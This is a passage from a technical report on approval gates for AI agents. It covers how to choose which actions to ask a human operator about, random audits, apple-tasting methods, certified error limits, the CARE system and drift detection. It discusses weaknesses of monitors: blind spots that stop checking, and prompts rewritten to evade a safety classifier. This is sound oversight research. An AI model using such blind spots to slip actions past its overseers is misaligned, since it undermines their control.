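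The proposed remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of field. Across six language models, this kept the error rate in destination fields between 0.0% and 0.3%, within the 1% limit. But when the system rejected every flagged call, agents completed only 9.9% of tasks, compared with 27.4% under a single average limit and 35.1% with no defence. Restoring flagged fields to values from a trusted source, instead of rejecting the call, raised the completion rate to 25.2%.

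Each threshold also needs its own labels. The researchers had between 145 and 531 destination fields per model for calibration, but at most 22 of these contained passwords or other credentials. Pooling all six models gave only about 91 credential fields, enough to certify a limit of roughly 3%. Grouping credentials with the other high-risk fields made a 1% limit possible for the group, but a group average can hide failures within the group, just as the overall average can.

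A simpler option for an approval gate is to ask about every action in a class that is too rare to certify, since the rarity also keeps the cost low. Fifty random audits a week would include an irreversible action about once every two and a half weeks, so collecting 299 labels would take over 14 years. A fixed rule to ask about all 80 irreversible actions each week costs 160 dollars a week and yields 299 labels in under four weeks. If the operator rejects none of them, the gate can certify 1% for this class, and the operator can consider relaxing the rule.

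Where even 1% is too much, the fixed rule should stay. Rahman and colleagues note that as the limit for a class approaches zero, their method becomes a fixed rule that blocks everything the detector flags. The RATION system of Du and colleagues also combines fixed and flexible limits. It always blocks a call that breaks an explicit instruction from the user, such as a spending limit. When a run only exceeds the usual amount of activity, the system prompts the agent to reconsider and then raises the activity threshold by 50%, so after three interventions the threshold is about 3.4 times the original. These activity thresholds don't provide any guarantee about harmful actions.

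A fixed rule fails when the features that trigger it are wrong. For example, it will miss a deletion that the tool marks as read-only. A rule that asks the operator for approval also depends on the operator's attention. If a bad action loses 20,000 dollars and the operator catches only 13.6% of them, each bad action sent to the operator still costs about 17,000 dollars on average, so the gate should block such actions or require a second person's approval.

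## Choosing which actions to ask about

Asking the operator about an action can help in two ways. The operator can stop a bad action before it runs, and the answer can improve how the gate handles similar actions later. The cost thresholds account only for the first benefit. Under them, the gate never asks about a file edit with an estimated 0.1% chance of an objection, even though that estimate could be wrong.

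### What a question protects

Without an answer, the gate runs or blocks the action, whichever has the smaller average loss. With the earlier values, running an action with objection probability $p$ loses $200p$ dollars on average, and blocking it loses $20(1-p)$. Asking an operator who always answers correctly avoids the smaller loss, so that loss is the value of the question before subtracting the cost of the interruption. This value is 0.20 dollars in the low band, 8 dollars in the middle band and 14 dollars in the high band. It peaks at about 18 dollars when $p$ is 9.1%, where running and blocking have the same average loss.

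Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, work out how to allocate a limited number of such questions. They study a classifier that can ask an expert for extra information, such as a patient's spoken medical history, in at most a fixed share of cases. The best rule is to ask whenever the expert's input reduces the expected loss by more than a cut-off, which depends on how many questions are allowed. A gate with 50 questions for 10,000 actions would use all 50 in the high band. But the proof assumes the models are already trained, so it doesn't account for how an answer could improve later decisions.

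### Asking where the answer is least certain

The standard way to choose questions is uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases whose answers are hardest to predict. For approvals, those are the actions with an objection probability near 50%. Ou hoped that the ask band would also select useful questions, in addition to protecting decisions, since it contains the actions for which the gate's predictions are uncertain.

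The simulated operator gave no support for that. With the same number of questions, the gate's decisions near the boundary were 76.5% accurate when the questions came from the ask band and 78.4% accurate when they came from random selection. Ou then ran a second comparison with and without an abrupt change in the operator's tolerance:

| Simulated operator | Questions from the ask band | Random questions |
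|---|---|---|
| Tolerance stays the same | 80.6% | 83.9% |
| Tolerance changes abruptly | 75.8% | 76.2% |

The ask band had no advantage over random questions, even with an operator who never changed. The gaps between the two are small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't establish that random questions are better.

Ou's explanation is that once the model becomes confident about a kind of action, that kind leaves the ask band and the gate never checks it again. If the model was wrong, or the operator later changes their mind, the model gets no label that would reveal this. The result with the steady operator suggests that early mistakes alone are enough to cause trouble.

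Uncertainty sampling also fails to distinguish actions the operator is split on from actions the learner has little data about. Suppose the operator has rejected 50 of 100 refunds and approved the only two calendar changes so far. Starting from no opinion, the learner estimates a 50% objection rate for refunds and 25% for calendar changes. Uncertainty sampling asks about another refund, which moves the estimate by half a percentage point. Asking about a calendar change would move that estimate to 20% or 40%. Ou suggests choosing questions by the information they are expected to provide, with a term for forgetting old answers. This would avoid the extra refund question. But when a model is confidently wrong, the information it calculates it would gain from checking is also zero, so only the forgetting term would make the gate ask again about actions the model confidently predicts are acceptable.

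The gate could also ask with a probability that shrinks as the score moves away from the threshold but never reaches zero. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) uses a formula by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues that asks with probability $b/(b+z)$, where $z$ measures the model's certainty and $b$ controls how often it asks. In a gate, $z$ could be the distance between the score and the threshold. An action at 0.1% is 2.3 below a 1% threshold, so with $b = 0.01$ the gate would ask about roughly 0.4% of such actions, or about 39 of the 9,000 in the low band.

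### Apple tasting

Learning theory calls the problem of never checking what one trusts "apple tasting". Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, defined a learner that must accept or reject each case and gets feedback only when it accepts. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, explain the name with the example of a packing plant worker who judges apples by their looks and can taste one to be sure, but the plant can't sell a tasted apple. For a gate, tasting means asking the operator, so tasting a good apple corresponds to asking a needless question, and sending a bad one to market corresponds to a false allow.

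Simply refitting the model after each answer can leave it permanently wrong. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves this for a family of models that includes close relatives of logistic regression. In its example, one kind of case makes up a tenth of the data, shares no features with the rest and lies close to the decision boundary. If an unlucky early sample leads the model to put this kind of case on the wrong side, the learner never gets another label for it.

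The same thing could easily happen in a gate. Suppose 1,000 of the agent's 10,000 weekly actions are of one such kind, and the operator would reject 2% of them. If the gate asks about the first 50, there is a 36% chance the operator rejects none. If the estimated rejection rate then falls below the 1% threshold, the gate lets all 1,000 run without asking every week from then on, including 20 that the operator would have rejected.

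The remedy is to check some trusted cases at random. Brantley and colleagues give one version from the longer treatment by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, *Apple Tasting* (2000). It checks a case that the learner considers safe with probability

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+1}{t}}$$

where $m$ is the number of mistakes so far and $t$ is the number of cases checked so far. After 100 checks without a mistake, the rate is 10%, and after 10,000 it is 1%. Three mistakes in the first 100 checks would double the rate to 20%. If the checks never find a mistake, this rule examines about 570 of the first 9,000 low-band actions and about 330 of the next 9,000. That is probably too many for one operator, but the shape is sensible, because the rate falls as evidence accumulates and rises when the checks find something.

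Brantley and colleagues tested the effect of random checks. Their system labels words in sentences, using a free but unreliable rule and an expensive expert, whom they simulated. Apart from the random checks, it consults the expert only when a second model predicts that the rule and the expert will disagree. This is close to a gate that asks the operator only when a judge model seems likely to be wrong. Without the random checks, the system learned faster but ended with substantially lower accuracy on two of three tasks. On the third, tagging parts of speech in Greek, the checks made little difference. Because some of the rule's answers were far more common than others, they kept a separate count of mistakes for each answer it could give. A gate could likewise keep separate counts for file edits and emails.

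Random checks don't always help. Jiang and colleagues report that Sculley found Helmbold and colleagues' method less effective than plain refitting at filtering spam. Spam and ordinary email share many words, so labels on one side of the boundary probably help classify email on the other. The permanent failure can happen only if some kind of case shares no features with the rest.

#### Letting uncertainty set the rate

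Grant and Leslie use Thompson sampling, which draws one set of weights at random from those still plausible and then acts as if they were correct. Suppose the best estimate for an action is 0.1%, or a score of −6.9, and the threshold is 1%, or −4.6. If the score's standard deviation is 2, the draw crosses the threshold 12.5% of the time, and each time it does, the gate queries the operator. Once more labels have reduced the standard deviation to 1, the rate is 1.1%. The query rate falls without a preset schedule, and the gate can compute and log the query probability. At a standard deviation of 0.3, however, the gate practically never queries the operator. If the operator objects to something that the features don't capture, the standard deviation can be this small even when the estimate is wrong, so Thompson sampling needs a minimum query rate as well.

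Theorists compare such methods by regret, the extra loss relative to the best rule in hindsight. Grant and Leslie prove that the regret of Thompson sampling grows roughly with the square root of $dT$, where $T$ is the number of decisions and $d$ the number of features. For a fixed number of features, 100 times as many decisions therefore lead to only about 10 times as much regret, so the average regret per decision keeps shrinking. Thompson sampling also beat earlier methods in their simulations.

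Most apple-tasting methods are randomized. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives the first widely applicable deterministic method, but it makes somewhat more mistakes in the worst case. There is little reason to use a deterministic method in a gate, since random checks add no overhead and give the learner known query probabilities.

Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order of the cases. If the operator objects to every action whose risk score is above an unknown cut-off, and no others, a learner with a backlog can start at the riskiest action and work down. It stops at the first approval, so it asks only one needless question. Depending on how complicated the possible rules are, the number of mistakes on $n$ cases stays constant, grows at most logarithmically, grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$ or grows in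 proportion to $n$. If no rule fits every answer, as is normal with a real operator, only the last two growth rates are possible. The learner also can't choose the order of live actions, which need a decision as they arrive, though it could do so when reviewing last week's log.

### When automatic decisions give no feedback

In apple tasting, asking is often the right decision anyway, so many labels require no extra questions. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a harsher setting. In each round the system either acts and learns nothing, or queries the correct answer, which always counts as a failure to decide. Random checks in a gate's low band are similar, because nearly every question there is useful only for learning.

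Their system chooses among a fixed list of thresholds. A threshold $m$ determines how many labels the system outputs: every label whose predicted probability is within $m$ of the most likely one. At $m = 0$ that is normally a single label, and at $m = 1$ it is all of them. If the correct label is in the set, the threshold earns a reward of $1 - m(1-\beta)$, so smaller sets earn more. If the correct label is missing, the reward is zero. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much coverage matters, meaning the share of rounds in which the system outputs a set containing the correct label. Each round works like this:

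1. With probability $\epsilon$, query the correct label. The system can then calculate the reward $R$ that each threshold would have earned, and it adds $1 - (1-R)/\epsilon$ to that threshold's running total.
2. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random, favouring those with high totals, and output its set. The system sees no result, so it adds 1 to every total.

The updates after queries offset the 1s added without feedback, which would otherwise look like counting silence as approval. The average change is $(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon - (1-R)$, which equals $R$, so the running totals are right on average. Inverse weighting relies on the same principle.

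The average regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln|M|}{\eta} + \epsilon T + \frac{\eta T}{\epsilon}$$

where $|M|$ is the number of thresholds and $\eta$ controls how strongly the draw favours high totals. The middle term is the cost of querying, and the last one grows when queries are too rare. Balancing the terms gives a query rate of $T^{-1/3}$ and regret of order $T^{2/3}$, which Skalse and colleagues show is the best possible order in this setting. For 10,000 actions that means 464 queries, or 4.6%. For a million actions, which the example deployment produces in about two years, it means 10,000 queries, or 1%. That is 100 a week.

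The guarantee is weak at these sizes. With 32 thresholds, coverage could fall short of $\beta$ by 22 percentage points after 10,000 actions and by 4.7 points after a million. Reducing the shortfall to one point would take about 105 million actions, or 200 years at 10,000 a week. These figures are averages over the system's random draws. With ten thresholds and 99% confidence, the regret bound after 10,000 rounds is about 7,000, which rules out very little. The proofs also assume that the sequence of cases doesn't depend on the system's decisions, but an agent often tries another route after a refusal.

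In practice the method did much better than its bounds. One experiment sorted prompts to a language model into 14 classes, one safe and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier had learned only from ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on those to 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade a safeguard. On the rewritten prompts, with $\beta$ at 0.75, increasing the number of thresholds from 8 to 64 cut the average set from 5.75 labels to 2.99 and lowered coverage from 77.6% to 72.1%. These coverage figures count a query as a miss, so the sets the system output were right slightly more often than the figures show.

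Skalse and colleagues also compared their own method with one that sees the correct label after every prediction. That method produced smaller sets at the same coverage, but the gap was modest given that theirs queried only about 5% of cases. A gate would still need more than these sets, because a set of three possible risks isn't enough to decide whether to run the action.

#### Why a fixed rate wins in the worst case

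Skalse and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of queries, querying every action with the same probability gives the best worst-case bound. If the query probability $\epsilon$ varies, the last term of the bound depends on the average of $1/\epsilon$. Suppose the gate makes 464 queries over 10,000 actions but puts 80% of them in the first half. The query rates are then 7.4% in the first half and 1.9% in the second, and the average of $1/\epsilon$ rises from 21.5 to 33.7. It rises because $1/\epsilon$ increases more in the second half than it falls in the first. In the worst case, the errors that matter are among the actions the gate queries least often.

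The result concerns a bound on regret, not regret itself. The researchers acknowledge that varying the rate may help when the data have a pattern to exploit. A gate's data have such a pattern, since objections are 300 times as common in the high band as in the low band. Equal rates therefore protect against a worthless score, but a gate with a reasonable score can do better by varying the rate.

### Choosing labels for a guarantee

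Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, show how to vary the rate of asking and still certify a threshold. Ordinary risk control assumes a random sample of fixed size. Their guarantee holds after every label simultaneously, so the operator can check the result each time and stop as soon as the threshold is certified.

For each candidate threshold, the learner starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each label that the error rate is below the limit. It gains a little money when the label shows no error and loses a lot when it shows one. If the true error rate is at or above the limit, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Once the money reaches that amount, the learner can declare the threshold safe with 95% confidence.

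For a limit of 1%, the largest permitted bet multiplies the money by 1.0101 for each label without an error. The money reaches 20 after 299 such labels, the same number as the ordinary method needs, but a single error loses all of it. With bets half that size, an error loses only half the money, but the learner needs 595 labels if there are no errors and about 734 if there is one.

With active labelling, the gate queries each action with a probability that can depend on its features, and it divides any error by that probability. The probability needs a minimum because an error found at a query probability of 1% counts as 100 errors, and the bets have to be small enough to withstand it. With a minimum of 10%, certifying a 1% limit takes at least 3,000 actions, queried or not. With a minimum of 1%, it takes at least 30,000, or about three weeks in the example. A low minimum therefore delays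 the certificate even if the gate queries many other actions at higher probabilities.

Above the minimum, Xu and colleagues show that the best query probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the error, given the action's features. For an objection with probability $p$, that is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The table applies this to estimating the objection rate across the three bands with 280 labels:

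| Band | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Labels at an equal rate | Labels in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.03 | 252 | 157 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 25 | 98 |
| High | 0.46 | 3 | 25 |
| Standard deviation of the estimated 75 objections | | 51 | 30 |

Equal rates would need about 780 labels to match the precision of the last column, so the proportional rule needs nearly two thirds fewer. It is also more precise than the earlier split of 90, 90 and 100, which had a standard deviation of 35. More than half of the labels still go to the low band because it contains so many actions, though a gate designed only for protection would put none there.

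Xu and colleagues set the limit at 10% in their experiments and let the system label at most 30% of cases. They ran 100 simulated trials of up to 2,500 labels each, and trials of up to 3,000 labels on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At every number of labels, choosing cases by their estimated standard deviation gave a tighter threshold than labelling everything or choosing at random. Fewer than 5% of trials ever produced an unsafe threshold. But the savings were on errors that are fairly common. If the gate makes no errors, the method has no variation to exploit and saves no labels. The guarantee assumes that the agent's work and the operator's preferences stay the same.

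### Before or after the action

A question can prevent harm only if the agent asks it before acting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output, and that oversight has to happen while the agent works. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for overseeing agents, puts its check immediately before each irreversible action. The supervisor is an AI model, and its instructions penalise it both for interrupting an agent that would have succeeded and for letting a mistake through.

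Questions asked only to learn the operator's preferences can usually wait until after the action runs. Stopping a low-band action to ask about it prevents an average of 0.20 dollars in losses but costs 2 dollars. The operator can review the action later, when there is time to read the full command. The gate should still select actions for review at random when the agent proposes them, so that outcomes cannot influence which ones get reviewed. The review screen should also hide the outcome until the operator has answered, because a harmless result will make a reckless action look acceptable.

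The reviewer needs everything that was available when the decision was made. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that screen and read research papers, and an auditor agent that re-checks 30 random decisions at each step. The auditor agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full review. The disagreements after full review came from papers whose full text the auditor couldn't open, so they aren't evidence about the agent's judgement. Samples of 30 are also small, so agreement on 27 of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 73% to 98%.

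*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a tier between running an action and asking about it. The agent announces a medium-risk action and waits, for example 30 seconds, so that the user can cancel. This gives some protection without requiring an answer, but the gate can learn little from silence unless the user saw the notice. The guide also suggests that a system could approve web searches automatically after a user has approved every previous one. Without random checks, such a system would never receive the rejections that could show it was wrong.

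### Batches and questions about rules

Reviews after the fact can go into one weekly batch, so that the operator does them in a single sitting instead of being interrupted many times. But a batch of 25 low-band actions contains something objectionable only about once in 40 weeks, and an operator who has never found anything will stop reading. Mixing in actions from the middle band helps. Shuffling also helps, because an operator who sees ten similar file edits in a row tends to make one decision for all of them. Batches should also be short, so that the operator keeps reading.

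A question about a rule can cover more actions than any batch. If the operator has approved all 40 deletions in a temporary folder, the true objection rate could still be as high as 7%. Asking "Is there anything in this folder you would want to keep?" may settle the matter in one answer. These questions work best about patterns the operator has already seen. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" when questioned in the abstract, which gives the gate no new information about what they would approve. The gate should keep randomly checking actions that a rule covers.

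### Spending a weekly budget

Suppose the operator of the example deployment agrees to answer 150 questions a week, or 30 each working day. One reasonable split is:

| Purpose | Which actions | Questions a week | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | All 100 in the high band | 100 | Before the action |
| Random checks, middle band | 1 in 60 | 15 | Weekly batch |
| Random checks, low band | 1 in 360 | 25 | Weekly batch |
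| Answers that could change a decision | Extra chance in the lottery | 10 | Weekly batch |

**Protection comes first.** The gate asks about every action above the ask threshold, which depends partly on the budget. At 2 dollars a question, the cost rule would cover the middle band too, which means 1,000 questions. An operator who sets the budget at 150 questions passes up questions worth 8 dollars each. That makes sense only if an interruption costs them at least 8 dollars, in which case the threshold rises to 4%. If an interruption costs only 2 dollars, the limit wastes about 5,400 dollars a week in the middle band.

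**Every band gets a minimum number of random checks.** The high band already meets it because the gate sends every action in that band to the operator. The 40 checks in the other two bands follow the proportional rule. They are too few for a useful estimate from a single week, which has a standard deviation of about 73 objections. Averaging over a year reduces this to about 10.

The minimum rate also determines how long a bad rule can go unnoticed. If the gate checks a fraction $q$ of the actions it runs, an average of $1/q$ false allows occur by the time it checks one, however common they are. That is 60 in the middle band and 360 in the low band, and twice as many if the operator misses half of the false allows they review. For payments of 20,000 dollars, 360 mistakes would be unacceptable, so the gate needs a fixed rule to ask about such payments every time.

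**The rest goes where an answer could change a decision.** Suppose the gate runs a kind of action without asking because its estimated objection rate is 3%, based on evidence equivalent to 50 observations. A rejection would raise the estimate to 4.9%, above the 4% threshold, and the gate would start asking. At 8 dollars a question, that saves 1.80 dollars per action. The chance of a rejection is 3%, so if the agent takes this kind of action 30 times a week, the question is worth about 16 dollars over ten weeks, or twice its cost. If the agent takes it once a week, the question is worth about 50 cents. If the estimate rests on 1,000 observations, one rejection raises it only to 3.1%, which is still below the threshold.

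This calculation accounts for only the next answer, so it undervalues actions for which several answers together would change the decision. It also depends on the current estimates, so the gate should use it only for the last few questions. The gate should give higher-ranked actions a higher chance in the lottery instead of taking the top ten, so that every label has a known query probability.

Some weeks will produce more than 100 high-band actions. The gate should then hold or block the excess, because running those actions would remove the protection just when the agent is acting most unusually. It also shouldn't use the questions reserved for random checks, since a sudden rise in risky proposals is a good reason to check whether the low band has changed too.

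## Keeping the gate valid while it learns

The learner refits the weights after each batch of answers, and each refit can change which actions run without asking. For example, a gate might have a starting level of −7, weights of 3, 2 and 3, a 1% threshold, and a certificate from last month's audits that at most 1% of the actions it runs are false allows. The operator then approves several deletions, and the refit lowers the weight on irreversibility from 3 to 2. The score for deleting a local file with no backup falls from −4 to −5, which lowers its objection probability from 1.8% to 0.7%, so the gate stops asking about such deletions. The certificate doesn't cover the new gate, because the audits were done on a gate that still asked about them.

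### Why an update voids the last guarantee

The same problem arises in automatic control. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one control policy isn't directly valid for the next, because a new policy leads to different situations. It adds a margin to cover the difference between the two policies. A gate can use a similar margin. If a refit moves no action's score by more than 0.2, lowering the score threshold by 0.2 ensures that the new gate runs nothing the old gate would have stopped. The number of false allows then can't rise as long as the agent's work and the operator's preferences stay the same. But this adjustment can only make the gate stricter, so loosening it requires new evidence.

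The existing answers are hard to use as evidence because earlier versions of the gate chose the questions. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes this as feedback covariate shift, in which each policy depends on past observations and determines which data come next. For example, the operator's answers in March shape the gate's weights for April, which determine what the operator sees that month. The answers are therefore not independent, and giving each one its own inverse weight doesn't explicitly account for that.

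Random audits that the learner never uses for fitting avoid both problems, because the learner can rescore them with the new weights and certify the new threshold. But this is slow, since certifying a 1% limit takes 299 labels without a false allow, or six weeks at 50 audits a week. The audits also lose their value if developers use them to choose between several updates.

Frequent certificates also lead to more errors. A gate that gets a new 95% certificate every week could get two or three wrong ones a year. It needs the guarantee defined in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which holds for the whole sequence with 95% probability. The betting method of Xu and colleagues provides this for one fixed score, but a refit changes the score. A simple way to cover refits is to give update number $k$ a share of $5\%/(k(k+1))$ of the permitted error, since these shares never add up to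 more than 5%. For a 1% limit, the first update then needs about 370 clean labels and the twelfth about 800. Refitting every few months therefore takes fewer labels than refitting every week.

### CARE: one set of answers for learning and calibration

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE (calibrated adaptive rectification and escalation), a system that uses each human answer to improve and recalibrate an AI model. An inexpensive AI model outputs a yes-or-no decision and a confidence level. CARE corrects both, then accepts the decision or refers it to a human. In a gate, the AI model would be the judge model.

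The design starts from an exact breakdown of the AI model's average squared error. Suppose a judge estimates a 5% chance that an operator will object to a certain kind of email, while half of all operators never reject such emails and the other half, the strict ones, reject 40% of them. After a few answers, the learner is either 25% or 75% sure that its operator is strict, with equal probability.

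| Source of error | In the example | Size | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A strict operator still rejects only some of the emails | 0.1200 | Ask the human |
| Excess risk | The answers don't settle whether this operator is strict | 0.0300 | Calibrate the threshold |
| Epistemic uncertainty | The answers separate this operator from the average one | 0.0100 | Adapt to new answers |
| Systematic bias | The judge's 5% is below the average rate of 20% | 0.0225 | Correct the judge |

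The total is 0.1825, the average squared difference between 0.05 and the answers, counting a rejection as 1 and an approval as 0.

CARE makes the correction with a Gaussian process. Ou uses one to model the operator's tolerance directly, whereas CARE models only the gap between the AI model and the human, so a good judge leaves less to learn. If $p_A$ is the judge's probability, $m$ the estimated correction and $v$ its variance, the corrected probability is

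$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) + m}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probit curve. Suppose the judge says 5% and the correction starts at 0 with a variance of 1. The uncertainty alone raises the estimate to 12%. If the operator then rejects the action, the estimate for an identical action rises to 35%. For another action that the judge put at 5%, with a kernel similarity of 0.72, it rises to 27%.

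CARE calibrates the corrected model without setting answers aside, using a method much like cross-prediction. For each group of answers, it fits an extra model with that group left out, so it can test that model on the group's answers. Each answer's test score is 0 if the model predicts it correctly and equals the model's confidence otherwise, so confident mistakes count most.

The test scores need weights because the questions weren't a random sample. With fixed query probabilities, the weight is one over the query probability. When earlier answers influence later questions, CARE swaps a held-out case with the new one, replays the log, and calculates how probable the recorded decisions to ask would have been in that order. It does the full replay only at checkpoints, which in the experiments followed batches of 32, 64, 128 and more new answers. Between checkpoints, new answers can improve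 the models but aren't yet used to test them.

The confidence threshold therefore varies from case to case. For a 5% error limit, CARE accepts a decision only if at least 97.5% of the weight belongs to models that agree with the decision and made no comparably confident mistake in their own test. Disagreement between the models raises the threshold, so more of the unfamiliar cases go to the human.

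A separate query rule selects more cases to ask the operator about, choosing those whose answers should make the model more confident later. The rule can't depend on the calibrated threshold, because every replay of it would then need its own calibration. Answers requested by this rule update the models immediately, while answers requested only for safety don't update them until the next checkpoint.

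#### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on four datasets, with ten random seeds each. It needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods they compared it with. The table compares CARE with selective escalation, which calibrates the AI model's own confidence without correcting it. The error limit is 5%.

| Dataset and decision | Cases sent to the human, CARE | Selective escalation | Final errors, CARE |
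|---|---|---|---|
| iSafetyBench: is there a hazard in this workplace video? | 21.7% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| nuPlan: will this car come close to a collision? | 26.6% | 50.3% | 4.4% |
| HateBench: is this text hateful? (one of eight detectors) | 21.5% | 54.0% | 3.7% |
| ASIMOV: should the robot carry out this instruction? | 50.8% | 90.5% | 4.8% |

CARE also sent fewer cases to the human as it learned, from 43.8% of the first 1,000 on nuPlan to 25.6% of the last 1,000. Continued learning wasn't the only reason it asked less. On iSafetyBench, a version that stopped learning after the first tenth of the data sent 26.7% of cases to the human, only five points more than the full system. Correcting the AI model's confidence made a large difference when the model was overconfident. At a 2.5% limit, using the model's stated confidence instead of confidence inferred from its probabilities raised selective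 escalation's query rate by 28 points but barely raised CARE's.

With a strict error limit of 1%, CARE sent 74.6% of the nuPlan cases to the human. The error rate slightly exceeded the limit in some HateBench tests, reaching 1.02% at a 1% limit and 5.31% at a 5% limit. The "human" answers were the datasets' own labels, which on nuPlan came from a more detailed simulation. In the experiments, CARE asked questions only when the confidence threshold required it, so the separate query rule wasn't tested.

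#### Which assumptions approvals break

The proof covers any AI model and any correction, however poor, but it assumes that the human is always right, which is clearly false for approvals. In the deployment with 10,000 actions a week, asking about the middle and high bands shows the operator 66 objectionable actions. An operator who misses half of them would approve 33, and CARE would count those approvals as correct decisions and learn from them.

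The proof also assumes that cases are independent draws from one unchanging source. But agents work in tasks, so their actions arrive in related runs, and a refusal affects what the agent proposes next. Grouping actions by task can help with the related runs, as Zhang and colleagues did on iSafetyBench by keeping clips from the same source video in one group. Grouping doesn't help when the operator's preferences or the agent change.

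Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee may be too weak. It limits the share of all cases decided wrongly, counting a false allow the same as a needless block. With a 1% limit, the example gate could again allow every action, so a gate would need a much lower limit or a separate one for false allows.

### When the agent or the operator changes

A new agent version may propose the same kinds of action in a different mix. If it proposes deleting files three times as often, each past approval or rejection of a deletion should count about three times as much. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts such reweighting, done before a known change, with methods that react afterwards. Whoever deploys the new version could measure its mix in advance by giving it old tasks and recording the actions it proposes without running them.

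Reweighting fails if the operator's preferences change. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) allows the cases to depend on everything that happened before, but assumes that the relation between a case and its answer stays the same. An operator who rejected most refunds in March and accepts them in June violates that assumption. Reweighting also fails for a new tool, which has no past answers. Ou's model starts such a tool in the ask band, but a weighted sum has no such default, so the tool's actions could run without approval from the first day if its provider marks it as read-only. The gate should therefore ask about the first few uses of any new tool, whatever their score.

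Operators can become stricter after one mistake. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports that in the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues, the proportion of users choosing "share always" fell from about 83% to 74% when the assistant brought in data the task didn't need. The cause of growing leniency is harder to identify, because a trusting operator and a tired one both approve more. Planted test prompts can help tell them apart.

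#### How quickly to forget old answers

Ou suggests three ways to give recent answers more influence. Time decay gives an answer from $a$ weeks ago a weight of $e^{-a/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight falls. A sliding window uses only the latest answers. Change-point detection uses all the answers until their pattern shifts, then discards the earlier ones.

Suppose an operator answers ten questions a week about one kind of action. The rejection rate is 2% for a year and then jumps to 10%. A simple change detector adds 1.61 to a running total for each rejection, subtracts 0.085 for each approval, never lets the total fall below zero and signals a change at 4.6. (The steps are the logarithms of how much likelier each answer is at 10% than at 2%.) It takes roughly 55 answers to notice the jump, or between five and six weeks. The table shows the average estimate if it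 does so after six:

| Method | 4 weeks after the change | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time decay, $\lambda$ = 10 weeks | 4.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| Sliding window of 20 weeks | 3.6% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Change-point detection | 2.6% | 10% | 10% |

Time decay reacts soonest, and this window is about as precise in quiet periods. The detector recovers fully after the alarm, but its new estimate rests on few answers, and it could miss a gradual change. The comparison also favors the detector, because its steps assume the correct new rate, which wouldn't be known in practice. Leniency takes much longer to detect, so evidence for loosening a gate accumulates much more slowly than evidence for tightening it. If the rate fell from 2% to 0.4% instead, a similar detector would need about 475 answers, or 11 months.

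Ou tested only time decay. The simulated operator's trust dropped abruptly at step 750 of 1,500. The share of actions the gate allowed collapsed and then recovered, and the gate's estimate for a fixed test action followed the change. The reported 99.7% accuracy in the test phase covers decisions from step 1,050 onwards, so it leaves out the 300 decisions right after the drop. Forgetting old answers doesn't produce new questions, as Ou notes, so all three methods still need random checks.

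#### Who has to prove what

Monitoring methods differ in what the gate does while the evidence is unclear. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a set tolerance. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead calculates an upper bound on the current error rate from a uniform sample of recent cases, and labels more cases when there are signs of change.

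Suppose the limit on the rejection rate is 2%, and the operator rejects two of 50 randomly checked actions that ran. Simple 95% bounds put the true rate above 0.7% and below 12%. An alarm that goes off only when the evidence shows the rate is above the limit would not go off. A gate that lets actions run only when the evidence shows the rate is below the limit would go back to asking. Going back to asking seems right for a new agent version, which has no record yet, but it would probably cause too many interruptions for an agent that has worked well for a year.

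### Thresholds that adjust after every answer

Online threshold rules adjust the threshold directly, without a model of what changed. Let $\theta$ be the score below which actions run, $\alpha$ the target rate of false allows, and $e$ equal to 1 after a false allow and 0 after any other action. The basic rule is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta(\alpha - e)$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\alpha$ = 1% and $\eta$ = 1, a false allow lowers the threshold by 0.99 and any other action raises it by 0.01. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, give the standard bound on how far the average error rate can be from the target after $T$ cases, $(B+\eta)/(\eta T)$, where $B$ is the range of possible scores. For a gate, only the upper side of this bound holds, because even running everything may cause fewer false allows than the target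 permits. If the threshold starts within a score range of 10, the average over 10,000 actions can exceed the target by at most 0.11 percentage points, however the actions or the operator change.

A gate can meet its average error target and still make many errors in one week. In the example deployment, running every action without asking gives an error rate of 0.75%. This is below the 1% target, so the threshold rises by about 25 points a week and is about 100 points too high after four weeks. If the operator then becomes strict, the gate makes about 100 false allows before it sends any action to the operator for approval.

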